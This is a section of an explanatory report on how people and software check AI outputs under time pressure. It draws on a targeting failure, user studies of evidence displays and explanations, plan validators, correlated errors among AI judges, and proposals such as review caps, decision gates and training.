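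A shorter list might not have saved the school, however. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority, so the compound could have been among the first 85 targets as easily as among the first 1,000. Planners without AI could also have kept the long list and checked it less. The same strike could have happened without AI, but nobody outside the inquiry has enough information to judge how much less likely the strike would have been.

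### The check that came afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had thought Maven was doing a similar check all along.

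The new functions could help with a list of 1,000 targets, because software can recheck every entry without waiting for a person to become suspicious. But if the 2019 note remained in a system the software could not access, the software would have to recognise the school from images or public sources instead.

Nobody has published how many outdated records the functions find, how many they miss, or how often they raise a false alarm. Staff most need to know how many are missed. Before the strike, some of them trusted a warning system that did not exist, and they will have more reason to trust one that works some of the time. If the functions miss one outdated record in five and reviewers stop looking at targets that aren't flagged, a fifth of the outdated records will go through unchecked.

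## Which changes to tools and procedures reduce the burden?

Software can do part of the checking. Palantir, for example, added functions that recheck the intelligence behind each target. An organisation can also make each claim quicker to check, send people fewer claims, or do some of the work before an emergency starts. Each approach can fail in a different way, and researchers have tested few of them on people who were short of time.

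### Evidence beside the answer

A tool can shorten the search time κ by showing the evidence next to the answer, but the kind of evidence makes a large difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, asked 162 people recruited online to judge AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 70% of the answers were correct. The researchers had an AI model write the wrong answers and made sure they looked as detailed as the correct ones.

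None of the three groups had a time limit. One could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
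| Accuracy on all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Accuracy on right answers | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The separate figures for wrong and right answers are calculated from the other averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups' overall scores were close enough for chance to explain the difference (p = 0.08), but people with explanations caught only two in five wrong answers. They scored well overall despite this because they accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were right.

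Compared with the full article, explanations saved 20 seconds per answer but let through about ten more errors per hundred answers. By Lijo's break-even method, that is worthwhile only if a missed error is less harmful than losing about three and a half minutes. This calculation leaves out correct answers that people wrongly rejected, which were rare in the explanation group. Passages saved 13 seconds per answer without letting more errors through, but people rejected about one in six correct answers, compared with one in eleven for the full article. Wrongly rejecting a report that someone is trapped could be worse than accepting a false one.

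The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model instructed to look for faults might have helped more.

The explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had written the answers, although participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, inferred from this that the AI was accurate, and then became less critical. This group judged only 13.5% of the answers to be wrong, less than half the true figure of 30%, which is consistent with that account. In Lijo's model, a checker who overestimated the AI's accuracy would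 spend less time on the next answer and miss more errors. The experiment didn't track whether people became less careful as they went along.

The researchers also cite older work on automation, which found that software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that recommends a decision makes them disengage. Software that shows passages gathers information and leaves the decision to the reader.

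For short answers, such as a location, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries drawn from several parts of an article, they did best with the full text and significantly worse with explanations. The claim that the lower town can be empty before high tide is more like a summary, because no three paragraphs of the overnight logs would be enough to check it. But passages might have helped someone catch the omission on the flood page, since a search for text resembling "pumping station 3 is running on its generator" would probably have found the engineer's message that the generator had fuel only until 08:00.

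*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to show what an AI answer omits. The tool splits the answer and its source papers into separate claims, links each claim in the answer to its evidence, and lists in red the relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source links.

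PaperTrail reduced participants' trust in the language model, which they rated 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2 when they used ordinary links (p = 0.015). But they edited the drafts no more than they did without it. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Nobody scored the accuracy of the finished texts, so some of the unedited passages may have been accurate.

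More than half of the participants blamed lack of time. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained that the system was slow, that it cluttered a laptop screen, and that they could read only a line or two of evidence at once. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people might use the tool better with practice, but a display that lays out every claim with its evidence still gives a hurried person more to read. The extraction software also found 88% of the claims that people had marked in abstracts, not all of them, so an empty red list doesn't prove that the answer is complete.

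In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that source links make answers easier to check and are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

### Checks with a rule behind them

Software can do some checks without a human reader. For example, a program can compare an aircraft's fuel load with the length of its route and immediately reject an impossible plan. It can test 300 plans almost as easily as three. *IFPV* (2026), a planning system for simulated air operations, runs a validator on the plans its language model writes. The validator checks each plan's resource use, its timing and the logic of its actions. If a plan fails, the system returns it to the model with a list of the broken rules, and the model repairs it.

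*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) recommends adding validators that block impossible actions. It describes tests of four language models on problems that took between 2 and 30 actions to solve. The models failed to reach the goal in most cases, usually because they planned actions whose preconditions were not met. They also rarely identified problems that had no solution. The most expensive prompting methods cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving the average success rate.

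Many plans involve preferences as well as rules. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that lets people write both in ordinary language. A user might mark "a worker can only take one shift at a time" as a rule and two consecutive days off as a preference. A language model translates the rule into formal logic. A model checker then examines every way the plan could unfold to see whether it ever breaks the rule, and an AI judge assesses the plan against the preferences. In user studies, people found the planner more useful with both types of constraint and no harder to use. The translation is the weak point, because if it is wrong, the software can prove that a plan obeys a rule the user didn't mean.

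Mathematicians face the same problem with computer-checked proofs. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that software can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone encoded, but people still have to check that it is the statement they intended. This saves a lot of work when the proof is long and the statement is short.

A fuel check has the same limit, since the software tests a plan against the fuel figure in its data and can't verify that the tank holds that much. In the Air Force's example of infrared weapons in cloudy weather, a validator would have caught the error only if someone had written a rule about the sensor and supplied a current forecast. Checking then becomes the work of maintaining rules and data. People can do most of it in advance, and one rule covers every plan.

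### Facts that change

Software is less reliable for checking information when the correct answer depends on current facts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change over time. With web search, the best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. This figure is not a guide to ordinary error rates, because newer models have since come out and experts had revised some of the questions until leading models failed.

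The two best systems failed mainly after the search. The models had often retrieved the right page but were then misled by another page that contradicted it. Picking the newest page would not have solved this, because a newer page may concern a different place or category. In a flood, for example, the latest message about a generator may refer to another pumping station.

People also had trouble keeping up with changing information. Of the mistakes Hu and colleagues found in the answer keys, 86% came from facts that had changed or pages that no longer supported the answer. An automatic checker that compares claims with a stored list of facts would have the same problem and could reject a true claim because its list was out of date.

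### Two checkers, one blind spot

How well AI models can check one another depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers measured repeatedly in 2026.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They then calculated how many fully independent judges would give as much information as n real ones:

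n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items. Ten judges built from five small open models had an r of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time on the main dataset. The correlation between their errors (r) was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were unrelated, but on about 4.8% with an r of 0.56. At that correlation, the second judge catches only two in five of the first one's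 mistakes.

Two other papers reported similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

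The overlap is smaller on some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that checked whether long pieces of AI work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding, while the two judges in the example above would have about 42% of their combined errors in common. The overlap was low partly because the models differed in strictness. In coding, for example, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory. Models are also more likely to make the same error on a legal question with one tempting wrong option than on a long report, where there are many different errors to make.

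Finding errors in a document is closer to what a duty officer needs. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4, from another company, raised this to 56.7% (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original. Song also lacks the raw output of the same-model reviews, so their results are harder to trust.

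Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors. A person can therefore use a second model's flags to decide what to check first, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the information is correct. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that an AI verifier does not relieve an accountable person of the work, because someone must verify the verifier. This claim is too strong if the organisation has already measured what the verifier misses. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this with a small set of trusted examples before relying on agreement between models.

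### Sending people fewer items

Raising the alert threshold immediately reduces the amount of checking, but the tool misses more real cases. In the earlier search of 10,000 messages, the AI tool found 19 of the 20 trapped people among 219 flags, which took 11 hours to check. If a stricter threshold produced 56 flags, 16 of them real, checking would take 2.8 hours, but the tool would miss four trapped people instead of one.

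With 11 hours available, the stricter threshold would be a bad choice, because the team could find three more people by checking for the extra eight hours. With only 2.8 hours, the team would find 16 people using the stricter threshold, but only about five if it checked the longer list in order of arrival, because it would get through just 56 of the 219 flags. A service that keeps the threshold low to avoid missing anyone may therefore miss more people when time is short, because their messages are still waiting in the queue.

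With a ranked list, the team doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance. It starts with the flags most likely to be real and continues for as long as it can. This works only if the ranking stays accurate in the unusual conditions of a crisis, and the list doesn't show which real cases it has left out. Under the stricter threshold, the 9,944 messages without a flag would contain four real cases. A team checking those messages at random would read about 2,500 of them, or 124 hours' worth, for each real case it found.

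When an AI system proposes plans, an organisation can ask for fewer so that officials have less to check, but it may lose the best one. The plans should differ in more than detail, so that a single fault doesn't spoil them all.

Naito proposes a cap for institutions that receive work from outside, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Naito's premise is that reviewers' load must not exceed their available time. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years, while slowing the growth of incoming work helps for longer.

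Under the proposal, reviewers work a fixed number of hours, and each submission gets a full review or waits. Software estimates the load from features it can count, such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content. It divides each count by the normal figure for the field to get x, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights, w, would come from records of how long past reviews took. If all the weights are 1, a patent application with twice the normal number of pages, claims and references scores 8. Anyone whose submission exceeds a set score, or who has used up their allowance, must spend their own time, in one version by waiting for hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito offers this only to show that the requirements can be met, and does not recommend it as it stands.

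In a simulation with 100,000 combinations of growth rates and other figures, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. It lost this advantage in most runs if submitters learned to get round the score within about six years. In the median run, reviewers still could not handle half of the demand in year 10, compared with 82% without the scheme. Naito calls it a way to buy time. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the ranges used for the simulated figures are assumptions.

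Most of the scheme would be dangerous in an emergency. A long, detailed report from a flooded street would get a high score for its length, and officials can't ask the sender to wait. But the scheme's idea of keeping each check thorough and making the backlog visible is worth adopting. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid. A service that shortens every check to keep up will still record every item as checked. If it instead stops after a fixed number of full checks, a commander can see how many items are left and decide whether to send help.

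### Work that can happen before the emergency

Old information is easier to catch if each record shows its age. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a test that gives the AI checker a reference date with every claim, because "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January 2025 and false a year later. But a recent date can make an old fact look new. Hu and colleagues included old claims on newly published pages among the material that can mislead a model. A record should therefore show when a person last confirmed the fact, rather than when someone last saved or copied the file.

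An organisation can also audit its tools in advance on the kind of task they will do in an emergency, though showing that a tool is safe to leave unchecked may take hundreds of error-free outputs. The audit should include the people who will use the tool. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used language models that are now old to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A hospital that audited only the models would have greatly overestimated how well people would do with them. Naito suggests planting known errors in routine work, which would show how many the staff catch.

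Training seems to help most when it is specific. In one study in the review, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. But descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved error detection in three kinds of task. A planner would probably gain more from hearing that a tool doesn't account for cloud cover than from a general reminder to be careful.

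CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, recommends that military commanders set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use AI systems to support decisions. It also recommends that operators train on a system's limits and that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance data with the specialists who test the system. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer who records the system's faults and its users' mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents.

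These proposals are sensible, and some address failures described earlier. A rule about the circumstances in which a tool may be used would stop a unit from relying on it in kinds of operations where nobody had tested it. A record of mistakes would let the unit calculate its own error rate. But CSET reports no test of whether certified units catch more errors, and certification also takes staff time.

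Someone also has to be responsible for each check, and before the Minab strike it was unclear who was. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a way to prevent such gaps in scientific research. They use the term "verification debt" for checking that is still outstanding when people begin to rely on a claim. An unchecked idea that everyone treats as provisional creates no debt until somebody bases a decision or another claim on it.

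They propose a shared map of the work. It shows each claim, whether a person or an AI system contributed it, which sources and assumptions it depends on, who must check it, and when they did. The team stops at set points, called decision gates, and may continue only if someone has checked the claims that the next step depends on or an accountable person has explicitly accepted the risk of proceeding without the check.

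On the flood page, the map would link the evacuation estimate to the claim that the care home is empty. If a phone call showed that the residents were still there, the estimate would automatically return for review. The duty officer could also order the evacuation without confirming that two boats were free, as long as the record showed that their availability was unconfirmed, so that the next shift would know which call to make first.

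The map takes time to maintain, and that time is hardest to find when the map would be most useful. Software could draft it, but people would have to correct the draft. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. A tick and a name show who was responsible, but not whether that person opened the logs. The authors present the whole scheme as something to test.

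### What has worked on people in a hurry?

The table separates measures that researchers have tested with people, with and without time pressure, from those that have only been proposed or tested in software.

| Measure | Evidence from people | Evidence under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI advice | Experiments | Yes, with an untimed comparison |
| AI explanations | Experiments | Yes; with a time limit, people became worse at telling good advice from bad |
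| Claim-by-claim evidence links | One experiment | About 20 minutes per task, with no untimed comparison |
| Retrieved passages | One experiment | None |
| Descriptions of where a tool fails | Experiments | None known |
| Rule-based checks of plans | User studies of everyday plans | None known |
| A second AI model as checker | None; tests on software only | None |
| Stricter thresholds and caps on options | None; calculations only | None |
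| Flow-by-Flow | None; proposal with a simulation | None |
| Dated records, named checkers and decision gates | None; proposal | None |
| CSET's training, certification and incident records | None; proposal | None |

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is the change with the best evidence under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered first followed fewer bad recommendations and took only a little longer. But this works only when a person has time to produce an answer. An officer can estimate how long an evacuation will take before looking at the tool's estimate, but doesn't have time to summarise sixty pages of logs before reading the tool's summary.
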